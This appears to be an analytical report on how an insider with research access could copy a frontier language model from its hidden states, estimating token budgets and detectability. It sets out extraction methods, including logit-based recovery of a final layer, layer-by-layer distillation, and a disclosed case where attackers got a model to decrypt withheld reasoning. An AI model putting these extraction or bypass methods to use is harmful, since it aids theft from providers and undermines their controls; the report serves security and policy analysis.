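# Copying a frontier model through its hidden states: how much data it takes and whether the provider would notice

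## What hidden states are and how they could be used to copy a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, using billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets during training. The companies behind the strongest ("frontier") models mostly keep the weights secret and offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and get text back. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, also need its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from question to answer. A provider that lets outsiders read activations makes this research possible, but may also give a thief the material to copy the model.

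### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the model over a stretch of text. It starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a starting vector, which is an ordered list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer takes the current vector for a token, computes a change, and adds the change to the vector:

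new vector = old vector + the layer's change

A typical layer has two steps. First, attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. Then a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The number of layers is the depth, *L*.

A hidden state is a model's vector for one token after one layer. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 60,000 hidden states in a model with 60 layers, and each is *d* numbers long. "Activation" is a broader term that also covers values inside a layer.

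After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*, with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole process as softmax(*W* · *g*(*p*)), where *p* is the prompt and *g*(*p*) is the final hidden state. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

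Meta's first LLaMA models have published widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so *W* turns a vector into a longer one. This is a security problem because the logits still contain only *d* independent numbers. Someone who collects full sets of logits from more than *d* different prompts will find that each new set is a combination of the earlier ones, and can work out the width from the point where this begins.

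Carlini and colleagues used this method on real products. For under $20, they recovered all of *W*, up to a change of coordinates, for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and measured their widths at 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the width and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Frontier developers generally do not publish widths and depths, so any such figure for a current closed model is an assumption unless someone has measured it this way.

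### What a student gets from its teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese labs of misusing it, also notes that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term traditionally often meant training on the teacher's probabilities over possible outputs. It now also covers training on text the teacher wrote and using the teacher to grade the student's work.

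What the student can pick up depends on what the teacher's owner lets out. Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is".

With text alone, the student's trainer sees only "Canberra". That provides about 15 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 32,000), enough to identify one token out of 32,000. Training makes "Canberra" slightly more probable in the student. Unless the trainer asks the same question many times, they can't tell whether the teacher gave "Canberra" nearly all the probability or split it between two cities.

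Logits give that information at once. They might put "Sydney" a distant second, with "located" and "the" lower and thousands of absurd continuations near zero. The student trains to match all these proportions, so it learns from the wrong answers as well as the right one.

Hidden states add the teacher's intermediate results, the vectors it computes before producing its output. In a common form of hidden-state distillation, the trainer pairs layers of the two models, such as layer 10 of the student with layer 20 of the teacher, and penalizes the squared distance between their vectors for the same token. If the vectors differ in width, a small trainable matrix converts one to the width of the other. The trainer usually adds this penalty to the ordinary one on logits or text, so the student has targets at several points along the computation as well as at its end.

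This is much more raw data per token, but not all of it may be useful. Each layer only adds a change to the vector before it, so neighboring hidden states overlap heavily. There is also no obvious reason to expect a student with a different width, depth or design to organize its intermediate computations the way the teacher does. Experiments are needed to determine whether hidden states reduce the token budget, the number of tokens a student trains on.

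Developers with access to a model's hidden states do use them for distillation. The *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists training on the teacher's inner activations among the common approaches to authorized distillation, meaning distillation within a company or from an open model whose license permits it. Adversarial distillers often have only the teacher's outputs.

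The brief is good evidence that the technique has ordinary engineering uses. It is weaker evidence about theft, because a company that distills its own model also has the weights, and can copy or project some of the teacher's parameters into the student before training starts. This gives the student a head start. Someone who has only activations must initialize the student some other way, perhaps from a model whose weights are free to download, so results from insiders don't directly apply.

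### Who the thief is, and what counts as a copy

The threat is a person or organization with approved research access but no access to the weights, such as a front for a competitor or one dishonest member of an honest team. The thief runs text through the model, saves the hidden states and trains a competing model on them. The original model does not have to generate any text, because a forward pass over a document the thief supplies yields hidden states for every token in it.

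This attacker is stronger than the usual one. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as someone who can send prompts and read outputs, within a query budget, but cannot see the model's internals.

Two publications on outside safety testing discuss more closely related risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, lists "Model Theft" and "Capability Reconstruction" among seven categories of risk from such testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that deeper access could make reverse engineering and weight theft easier where safeguards are missing. It also says that leaks by evaluators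 are unlikely and that companies can probably manage the risk.

"Copying a model" can mean three quite different things, and an estimate for one of them says little about the others.

**A near-exact copy** gives the same outputs as the original on every input. Carlini and colleagues call this aim fidelity. It does not require identical weights, and the outputs may not determine the weights anyway. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network of width 64 whose inputs occupied only 8 of the 64 dimensions. In one weight matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom had no effect on any output. Khilar's observer sees only the last layer's output, and someone who reads every layer would learn far more. But the same limit applies to each layer. If the thief's text never exercises some part of a layer, the hidden states contain no information about that part,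 and the copy may go wrong there on other text.

**A strong general student** performs about as well as the teacher on a wide range of tasks but makes its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues call this general functionality extraction in their survey. It needs a wide variety of prompts.

**The transfer of one valuable skill** is narrower still. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, and coding with tools, among the usual targets. The thief can use the whole token budget on text relevant to that skill and ignore the teacher's other abilities.

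A commercial rival would probably settle for a strong general student model or a copy of a single skill, because customers pay for good answers and few would care whether the product reproduces another company's quirks. A near-exact copy would appeal more to someone who wants to practice attacks on the original in private.

### Forms of access, in order of exposure

Providers have a reason to let outside evaluators see a model's internal state. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with this access test the model more effectively than those who can only send queries, and are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* proposes, as a compromise, giving outside researchers the minimum access their work requires.

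The policy literature sorts access into black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internals) and white-box (everything, or close to it). For the present purpose grey-box is too roomy a category. Hurel and colleagues place both logits and activations in it, though a handful of scores and a recording of every layer are very different things to lose. It is more useful to rank the forms of access by egress, the data that leaves the provider's systems:

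1. Text. This is what ordinary customers get, one token per step.
2. Logits. A full set exposes more than it may seem to. Once an attacker has recovered *W*, each set of logits converts back into the final hidden state, up to a change of coordinates, as Khilar points out. Full logits are in effect hidden-state access for one layer. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API in 2024 that returned them all; what they found were the scores of the top few tokens.
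3. Results of server-side execution. The researcher's code runs next to the model, and only chosen results leave, for instance an average over a thousand prompts. The rank of this form is loose. One number per document exposes less than logits do, whereas code that may return whole vectors amounts to raw access under another name.
4. Raw activations. These range from the hidden state of a single layer to full-depth capture, which records the hidden state after every layer for each token.

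### The public record by December 2026

No theft of hidden states appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026, and the known campaigns took text. In September, a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), described Chinese firms sending requests through APIs, cloud providers and proxy services to obtain skills such as software engineering and mathematics.

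On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed the closest thing to a theft of a model's internals. The operators wanted "protected reasoning", the working that a model writes out before its answer and that OpenAI withholds from users. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, then asked the model in another conversation to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. Protected reasoning is text, whereas hidden states are vectors, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the operators obtained any vectors.

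The case shows that a statement about what thieves lack can quickly go out of date. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full nonpublic reasoning chains or token-level probabilities. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed an attack on the reasoning chains.

The lack of reported thefts through hidden states is not very reassuring either. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, which leaves few people in a position to attempt such a theft. The lack of reports may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity, and we can infer little from it about whether a theft would work. The available evidence on that question is indirect and consists of distillation experiments that researchers ran for other purposes and arithmetic on the sizes of models.

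Two questions follow for a provider that is thinking of opening its activations to researchers. One is how much data a copy would take. The volume is a simple product:

bytes = tokens × layers recorded × *d* × bytes per number

For an open model, everything here except the number of tokens is known or can be chosen. That number is hard to estimate because it depends on which of the three aims the thief has and on how much the copy can learn from each hidden state.

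The other question is whether the provider would notice. Honest researchers also collect activations in bulk, especially for dictionary training, which trains networks such as sparse autoencoders to break activations into interpretable features. If a useful copy takes far more data than the largest honest project, a cap on volume would stop the thief without restricting the research. Otherwise, the provider would have to look at something other than volume.

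## How few tokens could suffice in principle

The number of tokens has a rough theoretical minimum, which comes from counting unknowns and equations. Finding two unknown numbers takes two independent equations, and finding a model's *P* unknown weights takes about *P* of them. Each number in a recorded hidden state supplies one equation, because it is the result of a known kind of calculation with unknown weights. Full-depth capture yields *L* × *d* numbers per token, so

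minimum tokens ≈ *P* / (*L* × *d*)

A dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, has roughly 12*d*² weights per layer. Attention uses four *d* × *d* matrices, for a total of 4*d*² weights. The feed-forward network usually expands each vector to four times its width and shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4*d*² weights each. With *L* layers, *P* is about 12*Ld*², and dividing by *L* × *d* gives 12*d*.

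The number of tokens needed does not depend on the model's depth. A deeper model has more weights to find, but each token also yields proportionally more numbers, because it provides data on every layer.

### The count for four open models

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model of 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rule of 12*d* gives about 196,000 tokens. Llama's attention matrices are smaller than standard and its feed-forward matrices are larger, but the differences nearly cancel, and using the actual matrix sizes gives about 195,000. At Meta's figure of 3.94 characters per token of English, that is the length of a long novel.

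Most of the largest open models now use a different design, the mixture of experts. Each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Extra experts add weights without adding numbers to the hidden state, so the minimum number of tokens rises. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, and *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of inference speed, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The minimum is therefore 1.5 million tokens, compared with 86,000 for a dense model of the same width.

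Two open models from 2026 also have published shapes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the model card, *Kimi K3*, gives those for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The parameters, layers and widths in the table are published, and the last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Numbers per token | Minimum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 2.06 million | 196,000 |
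| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 437,000 | 1.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 437,000 | 3.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 667,000 | 4.2 million |

These are tiny amounts of text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about nine million times its figure in the table.

In both of the newer models, each layer takes in more than one vector per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes four from layer to layer. Recording all four would give the thief four times as many numbers, but the extra numbers would mostly repeat the rest, because each layer still computes a single change of width 7,168 and adds it to the four vectors in different proportions. The formula counts them all as new information, so its estimate of 0.9 million tokens is too low. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that layers in Kimi K3 also read the vectors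 of earlier layers. Full-depth capture would include those vectors, but the thief would have to treat them as additional inputs to each layer.

The same count for a closed frontier model would rest on assumed figures.

### Where the count is exact

The count is exact for a linear layer, which only multiplies its input by a matrix. If the width is 3, the matrix has nine unknown weights. Each token gives three equations, so three tokens with linearly independent input vectors give the nine equations needed to solve for the matrix. In general, *d* independent inputs are enough for a layer of width *d*, and more data only protects against rounding errors.

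Carlini and colleagues applied this in 2024 to steal a final layer. They saw only the layer's outputs, so they could not determine the coordinates. A thief who also had the final hidden states would not have that ambiguity.

Even the small ada and babbage models took millions of queries, because the researchers had to assemble each full set of logits from many requests. Their $2,000 estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo was for the cheaper of two versions. For the other, finding the width alone cost $800, and they estimated that recovering the matrix would cost $8,000.

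OpenAI approved the experiments in advance and later confirmed the widths. The later changes to OpenAI's and Google's APIs resembled defenses the paper suggests, such as refusing to adjust the scores and return them in the same request.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond one layer, because the rest of the model is not linear.

### What breaks the count

A feed-forward network multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The number of unknowns is the same as before, but no formula gives the weights, so the thief has to search for weights that fit. This is usually done by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Even with enough equations, the search may not find the solution.

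The problem is hard because hidden states don't include the values between the two matrices. With those values, it would split into two linear problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setting in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. In the form of encrypted inference they examined, the customer's computer handles the nonlinear steps and so receives values from inside each layer, in scrambled order. They recovered the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, at an estimated query cost of about a dollar each. In theory they needed only as many queries as the model's largest dimension, but they used 16 times as many because their recorded vectors were so similar that the equations were nearly redundant.

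Values from inside a layer can expose its weights much more directly than the hidden states before and after it, so a provider should not treat all activations alike.

Research on nonlinear layers has also advanced since 2024. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers the structure of feed-forward networks from their inputs and outputs alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) extends recovery to a complete layer, including attention, normalization and the feed-forward network. The conditions favor the attacker, who chooses the layer's inputs and works at arbitrary precision, and the layer has no positional encoding, the part of a normal model that tracks word order. A thief with research access can choose only the text, so the input to layer 50, for example, is whatever the first 49 layers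 compute from it, in the provider's number format.

Number formats matter because a hidden state is a running total, so the thief has to subtract the vector before a layer from the vector after it to isolate what that layer did. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each number by up to 0.4%. If a layer changes a number by 5% (an assumed figure), the rounding error can be 8% of the change. Using more tokens helps average out this error.

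Low-precision weights could in principle reduce the number of tokens a thief needs. Kimi K3 stores each weight in about 4 bits, so there is less to learn about each one. Counted in bits, with hidden states at 16 bits per number, the minimum for Kimi K3 falls from 4.2 million tokens to about 1 million. But this advantage is hard to use. Carlini and colleagues considered it for their single matrix and noted that finding the one solution that fits the rounded values is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases.

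The equations also have to be independent, but hidden states are correlated. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's final hidden states occupy only 757 of their 768 dimensions, however many prompts one sends. Weaker correlations are also a problem, because if the hidden states hardly vary in some direction, the thief learns little about what the layer does with that direction, and rounding error may hide even that.

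### Rare knowledge and idle experts

The count treats all weights as equally easy to reach, but many of the facts stored in a large model are seldom relevant. If a fact is relevant once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text, a random sample of 1.5 million tokens, the minimum for DeepSeek-V3, has an 86% chance of missing it. The thief can do better by choosing texts that cover many subjects, but a few million tokens is only about a shelf of books, which limits how much they can cover.

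A thief who wants only a model's reasoning ability may be able to ignore many of its parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash. The two base models scored almost the same on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems (87.5 and 86.9), but Pro scored much higher on SimpleQA Verified, which tests obscure facts (55.2 against 30.1). This suggests that many of Pro's additional parameters store facts.

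The formula gives the minimum number of tokens needed to determine every weight. A student can imitate a model without having the same weights, so a useful student may need fewer tokens. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) distinguishes between recovering weights and imitating behavior for classifiers, and adds that accurately recovered weight directions may not produce a useful classifier.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token in most layers, so each expert processes about 1/32 of the tokens on average. The minimum of 1.5 million tokens already accounts for this and does not need to be multiplied by 32. With 1.5 million tokens, an average expert processes about 48,000. Each of those gives 7,168 numbers, or 344 million in total, which are divided among the eight experts active for each token. That leaves about 43 million equations per expert, close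 to the 44 million weights per expert implied by the matrix sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

The main problem is uneven use of the experts. Copying an expert that receives a tenth of an equal share of the tokens takes about ten times as many tokens overall, and an expert that the thief's text never activates yields no data. Developers train their models to spread tokens across experts, but that balance holds for the varied text used in training and may be quite different for a thief who sends only Python code. The newer models are sparser still, with an average expert processing 1/64 of the tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 1/56 in Kimi K3. In V4-Pro's first three layers, the choice of experts depends only on the token's identity, so the thief's text would also need a broad vocabulary.

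Idle experts matter less to a thief who wants only one skill. If ordinary programming tasks never activate an expert, a copy meant for programming can probably do without it, but a near-exact copy is incomplete without it.

### Many shallow problems instead of one deep one

Even where the count fails, hidden states could make the learning problem much easier. A student trained on text gets an error signal only at the end of the computation, and that signal has to be traced back through many layers to find which ones to adjust. Full-depth capture gives the thief the correct input and output of every layer, so the thief can treat each layer as a separate, shallow problem and train them all in parallel on the same tokens.

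A standard example from learning theory is parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. If only some of the bits count and the learner doesn't know which, gradient descent has great difficulty learning the rule from final answers alone. If the training data also includes the correct running result after each bit, every step is trivial to learn because the result either flips or stays the same.

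Far fewer formal results exist for language models. *Demystifying Low-Rank Knowledge Distillation in Large Language Models* (Soarez, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes activation matching, but its student's weights are projections of the teacher's weights, which our thief doesn't have.

The best practical evidence comes from NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), which made more efficient versions of Llama models by replacing parts of layers with smaller or simpler ones. Each replacement was trained separately to reproduce the original layer's output from the original model's hidden states. With 250 million training tokens per replacement, a model based on Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and with 1 billion it scored 78.5. The original scored 81.7. The larger budget helped more on a test of conversation, raising the score from 8.51 to 8.98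 out of 10.

Training layers separately has a drawback, which is that their errors build up. Each layer learns from the teacher's correct hidden states, but in the finished copy it receives the slightly wrong output of the copied layer before it. Suppose that every layer in a copy of Llama 3.1 405B adds an error of 1%, an assumed figure. If the errors are independent and later layers pass them on unchanged, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the depth:

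1% × √126 ≈ 11%

If the errors instead compound, the result is off by a factor of 1.01¹²⁶, or about 3.5, and the copy is useless. Real models could fall between these cases or outside them, since a layer can also shrink the errors it receives.

Li and colleagues measured a similar effect. Their recovered weights were close to the originals, but the assembled copies predicted text less well. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 31.8 to 44.5 for Pythia-70m and from 21.1 to 47.9 for GPT-2. At most six minutes of additional training brought it down to 32.4 and 21.2. A little training can evidently repair errors of this size in a small model whose weights are nearly right, though Li and colleagues warn that recovery gets less accurate as models grow.

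Bercovich and colleagues also finished by training the whole model together. This took 45 billion tokens for their main model and raised its MMLU score from 78.4 to 80.2.

Puzzle is much better evidence that layers can train separately than of how many tokens a thief would need, because the replacements started from the original model's weights and many parts of the original stayed in place. The model presumably inherited most of its science and mathematics knowledge this way, which probably also explains why the method worked with unsuitable text. After training only on Project Gutenberg books, which are mostly literary, the model still scored 64.5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, compared with 70.4 after training on a varied mixture.

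One control experiment by Bercovich and colleagues shows how much the inherited weights matter. They took the full Llama 3.1 70B design, replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it on 10 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the minimum of 12*d*. It scored 23.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. But this control did not start with layer-by-layer training, the step that makes the problem shallow. They report no run that trains each layer from random weights on the teacher's hidden states, which would be the experiment closest to the thief's position.

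## How many tokens published distillation experiments used

Researchers have distilled language models on from tens of millions to 512 billion tokens. Much of this variation comes from the student's initial weights. A student that starts with the teacher's own weights, which the thief doesn't have, needs far fewer tokens than one that starts with random weights.

The experiments also differ in whether they used hidden states at all, and what matters for theft is how many tokens the hidden states save. The gain factor *g* measures this:

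*g* = tokens needed without hidden states ÷ tokens needed with hidden states added

*g* is the number of tokens a student needs without hidden states divided by the number it needs with them to reach the same quality. If a student needs 100 billion tokens of logits to reach some test score, but only 50 billion when its trainer adds hidden states, *g* is 2. If hidden states don't help, *g* is 1. The baseline student can train on text or logits. Logits are the harder baseline to beat. They are also fairer here, because a thief who records the final hidden state and knows the matrix *W* can compute the logits anyway.

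### Students that start from random weights

*A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the closest published test to the thief's position. The team trained a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher of the Gemma 3 design, with 34 layers and a width of 2,560, and then trained two students from random weights. The 123-million-parameter student was trained on up to 108 billion tokens of web text, and the 735-million-parameter student on up to 168 billion.

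For each token, they saved the teacher's 128 highest logits and the hidden state of its middle layer. They tried two ways of using the hidden states. One penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's hidden states throughout training. The other trains only the lower half of the student to match the teacher's middle layer for the first 1% to 5% of the budget, then switches to ordinary distillation on logits. They gave every method the same amount of computation and tried a range of settings for each.

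These are each method's best results, measured in log-perplexity on web text the students had not seen. Lower is better, and the teacher scored 2.397.

| Training signal | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Text and logits | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Text, logits and hidden states together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hidden states first, then text and logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

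For the larger student, logits improved the score by 0.030, and hidden states added at most another 0.002. Guigon and colleagues lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to tell whether so small a difference is real. They report that the two-stage method beat logits on this measure at every combination of settings, though the gains came mainly at settings where plain logit distillation did badly. On the larger student's other six tests, logits alone did best on three and a hidden-state method did best on the other three.

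The two-stage runs used the same amount of computation as the logit runs but processed a few percent more tokens, because matching the middle layer uses only half of the student and so takes less computation per token. Correcting for this difference would make the hidden states look slightly worse. In this experiment *g* was about 1.

Many earlier studies found clear gains from hidden states, and Guigon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most of those studies compared methods at equal numbers of tokens, although some hidden-state methods need more computation per token. Most used models such as BERT, which read text but don't generate it, or students that already had general training. They also rarely tuned the logit baseline as carefully as the new method. Finally, the technique was designed for small image models and may need more redesign to work well on large language models.

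The point about computation matters less to a thief. A company that wants a cheaper model cares about the total cost of training, but a thief whose access limits how many tokens they can record would gladly use more computation on each one. Some of the earlier gains could therefore help a thief even if they are useless for ordinary engineering.

Guigon and colleagues also saved only one layer of 34 because storage was limited, whereas full-depth capture would save them all. They chose the middle layer to follow the original work on image models. Their students were about 4.5 and 27 times smaller than the teacher, so they couldn't follow its computation step by step. A thief could build a student with the teacher's depth and width and match every layer.

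*What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026) suggests that the choice of layer matters in image generators. It matched one teacher layer at a time in short training runs and found that matching helped most where a simple linear formula could not already reconstruct the teacher's features from the student's. The usual measure of similarity between the two models ranked the layers in nearly the reverse order of usefulness. Language models may behave differently, but a weak result from one conventional layer doesn't rule out a better result from another.

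### Larger students need more tokens

A thief who wants to match a frontier model needs a student far larger than 735 million parameters. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how size affects distillation on logits, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula has roughly this form:

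student's loss = teacher's loss + *c* × (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵞ

Loss is the log-perplexity, *N* is the number of parameters in the student and *D* is the number of tokens. *A*, *B* and the exponents are positive constants fitted to the experiments, and *c* depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student.

The token budget grows with the student's size because more tokens shrink only the second term in the brackets. The first term depends on the student's size. For a small student it soon becomes the main limit, and further tokens hardly help. It is smaller for a large student, which therefore keeps benefiting from data for longer, and stopping early wastes much of that student's capacity.

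For ordinary training, a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Busbridge and colleagues used this ratio for many of their runs. It gives 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter student, 1.4 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter one, and 8.1 trillion for one the size of Llama 3.1 405B. These figures are calculated from the rule, and the larger ones are for students far bigger than those in the experiments. The rule describes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, not the minimum number of tokens, so someone with plenty of computation and few tokens would choose a different ratio.

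Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training when tokens are scarce, but that ordinary training catches up given enough data. The larger the student, the more data this takes. A teacher's logits therefore help most when someone is training a large model on a limited budget, which is roughly a thief's situation.

They also observed a "capacity gap": beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student because the student lacks the capacity to match it. A thief therefore can't avoid needing many tokens just by distilling a frontier model into a very small student.

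### Students that start from an open model

A thief has little reason to use stolen tokens to teach a student grammar and common facts, because the student can start from an open model that already has them. The thief can then use the teacher only for what the open model lacks. Starting from an open model does not count as inheriting weights in the sense used here, because the weights don't come from the teacher.

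*PA1-OPD* (October 2026) distills the logits of OLMo2-7B into two versions of OLMo2-1B, one taken early in training, after 63 billion tokens, and one taken at the end. Each student then trains on about 10 billion more tokens, or 10 per parameter. The experiment used a small teacher and no hidden states, so it shows what researchers consider a reasonable budget, not how many tokens a thief would need to match a frontier model.

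Transferring a single skill can take far fewer tokens. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes transferring mathematical ability from an 8-billion-parameter math specialist based on Llama to Gemma 2 2B, a general model with a different vocabulary. Training on about 0.6 billion tokens raised the student's average on two mathematics tests to 53.3%, compared with 8.7% for the standard chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 74.6% for the teacher.

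However, most of that improvement didn't need access to the teacher's probabilities. A student trained only on the text of the same worked solutions scored 51.7%. The solutions came from the dataset the teacher had trained on, which made them unusually suitable for training the student. The method can also match hidden states, but this helped mainly in some cases where teacher and student shared an architecture.

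Different architectures are a problem because two models can use unrelated coordinates for the same information. In *OPRD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The cosine similarity of their full hidden states was about zero. Fitting linear maps from both models into a shared space raised the similarity to 95% with eight dimensions, but only to 77% with 2,048. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two models share a few main directions, and that forcing the student to match the rest mostly adds noise.

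Hidden states worked much better when the two models had a common origin. In the main experiment, the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. The student wrote answers to competition mathematics problems and learned to match the teacher's hidden states on those answers. It came close to the teacher's scores, whereas students trained on the teacher's probabilities for one or 16 tokens per position leveled off at lower scores.

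This is hard to turn into a value of *g*, because the ratio has no finite value if the student without hidden states never reaches the target. Yang and colleagues also report that their method was 1.44 times faster, but they were comparing the time taken for the same 500 training steps, so this isn't a saving in tokens. A thief could be in this favorable position if a company had built its closed model by further training an open one, which the thief could also download. If the company trained its model from scratch, no such relative is available.

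Gains were smaller in ordinary instruction training. *MTA* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) added a form of hidden-state matching to three existing distillation methods and trained on 15,000 instructions. For a small GPT-2 student, the average score for word overlap with reference answers rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points, to between 19.9 and 21.5, compared with 22.6 for the teacher. The students had their own pretrained weights and came from the same model families as their teachers. A gain in score at a fixed amount of data doesn't give *g* either, unless the researchers also report how many more tokens the baseline would need to reach the same score.

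### Students that inherit the teacher's weights

The most striking claims of efficiency come from methods that start with the teacher's weights. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, introduced Low-Rank Clone, which makes each of the student's matrices from the corresponding matrix in the teacher:

student's matrix = teacher's matrix × projection matrix

Training adjusts the projection matrices and a few scaling values. The student never learns its main weights separately, so the method can't run without the teacher's weights.

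A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens averaged 64.98 on nine benchmarks, while Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 63.17. Another student, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 63.48 after 10 billion tokens. But its teacher, Llama 3.2 3B, had trained on 9 trillion tokens, and the student inherited much of what the teacher had learned through the projected weights.

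Hao and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately in shorter runs of 2.5 billion tokens. A version that kept the projected weights and the logits but didn't match activations took more than twice as long to reach a loss of 3.0. A student in the style of TinyBERT, an older method, started from random weights and matched the teacher's attention activations and layer outputs. It took nearly 2.7 times as long as Low-Rank Clone.

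These ratios compare training time, not tokens. Low-Rank Clone processed 84,000 tokens per second and the TinyBERT-style method 65,000, so the factor of 2.7 in time corresponds to about 2.1 in tokens. Low-Rank Clone also reached the target loss early in training, and its loss had fallen further, to 2.64, by the end of the run. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly the methods improve at first than of how many tokens they need to finish.

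The most useful activations came from the feed-forward networks. Removing the penalty on one set of values inside these networks, called the gate, raised the final loss from 2.639 to 2.677. Removing any single attention penalty made no difference or slightly lowered the loss. When Hao and colleagues removed all the attention penalties, the student fell behind at first and then recovered, but when they removed all the feed-forward penalties, it did not catch up.

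A recording of the hidden state after each layer doesn't include the gate values. The thief would get the combined effect of attention and the feed-forward network, which is a weaker signal than the one Hao and colleagues used. A provider that also released values from inside the layers would make this kind of training easier.

Even with projected weights, the student lost a good deal of factual knowledge, scoring 0.48 on a set of factual questions where the teacher scored 0.85. Masking the 50 feed-forward neurons that responded most strongly in the teacher reduced the student's score to 0.33, while masking 50 random neurons left it almost unchanged. The student evidently kept many facts in the same places as the teacher, as one would expect from inherited weights.

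The choice of text mattered too. A student trained on 10 billion tokens of text selected for educational value averaged 62.48, slightly higher than one trained on 20 billion tokens of less carefully selected text, which averaged 62.12. A thief can choose what to run through the model, so careful selection might reduce the number of tokens needed as much as hidden states do.

### Replacing attention and keeping the rest

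Some methods need even fewer tokens because they change only one part of the model. They replace attention, which requires a lot of computation on long texts, with a design that keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters this way, using 350 to 700 million tokens each. The largest conversion cost less than $2,000.

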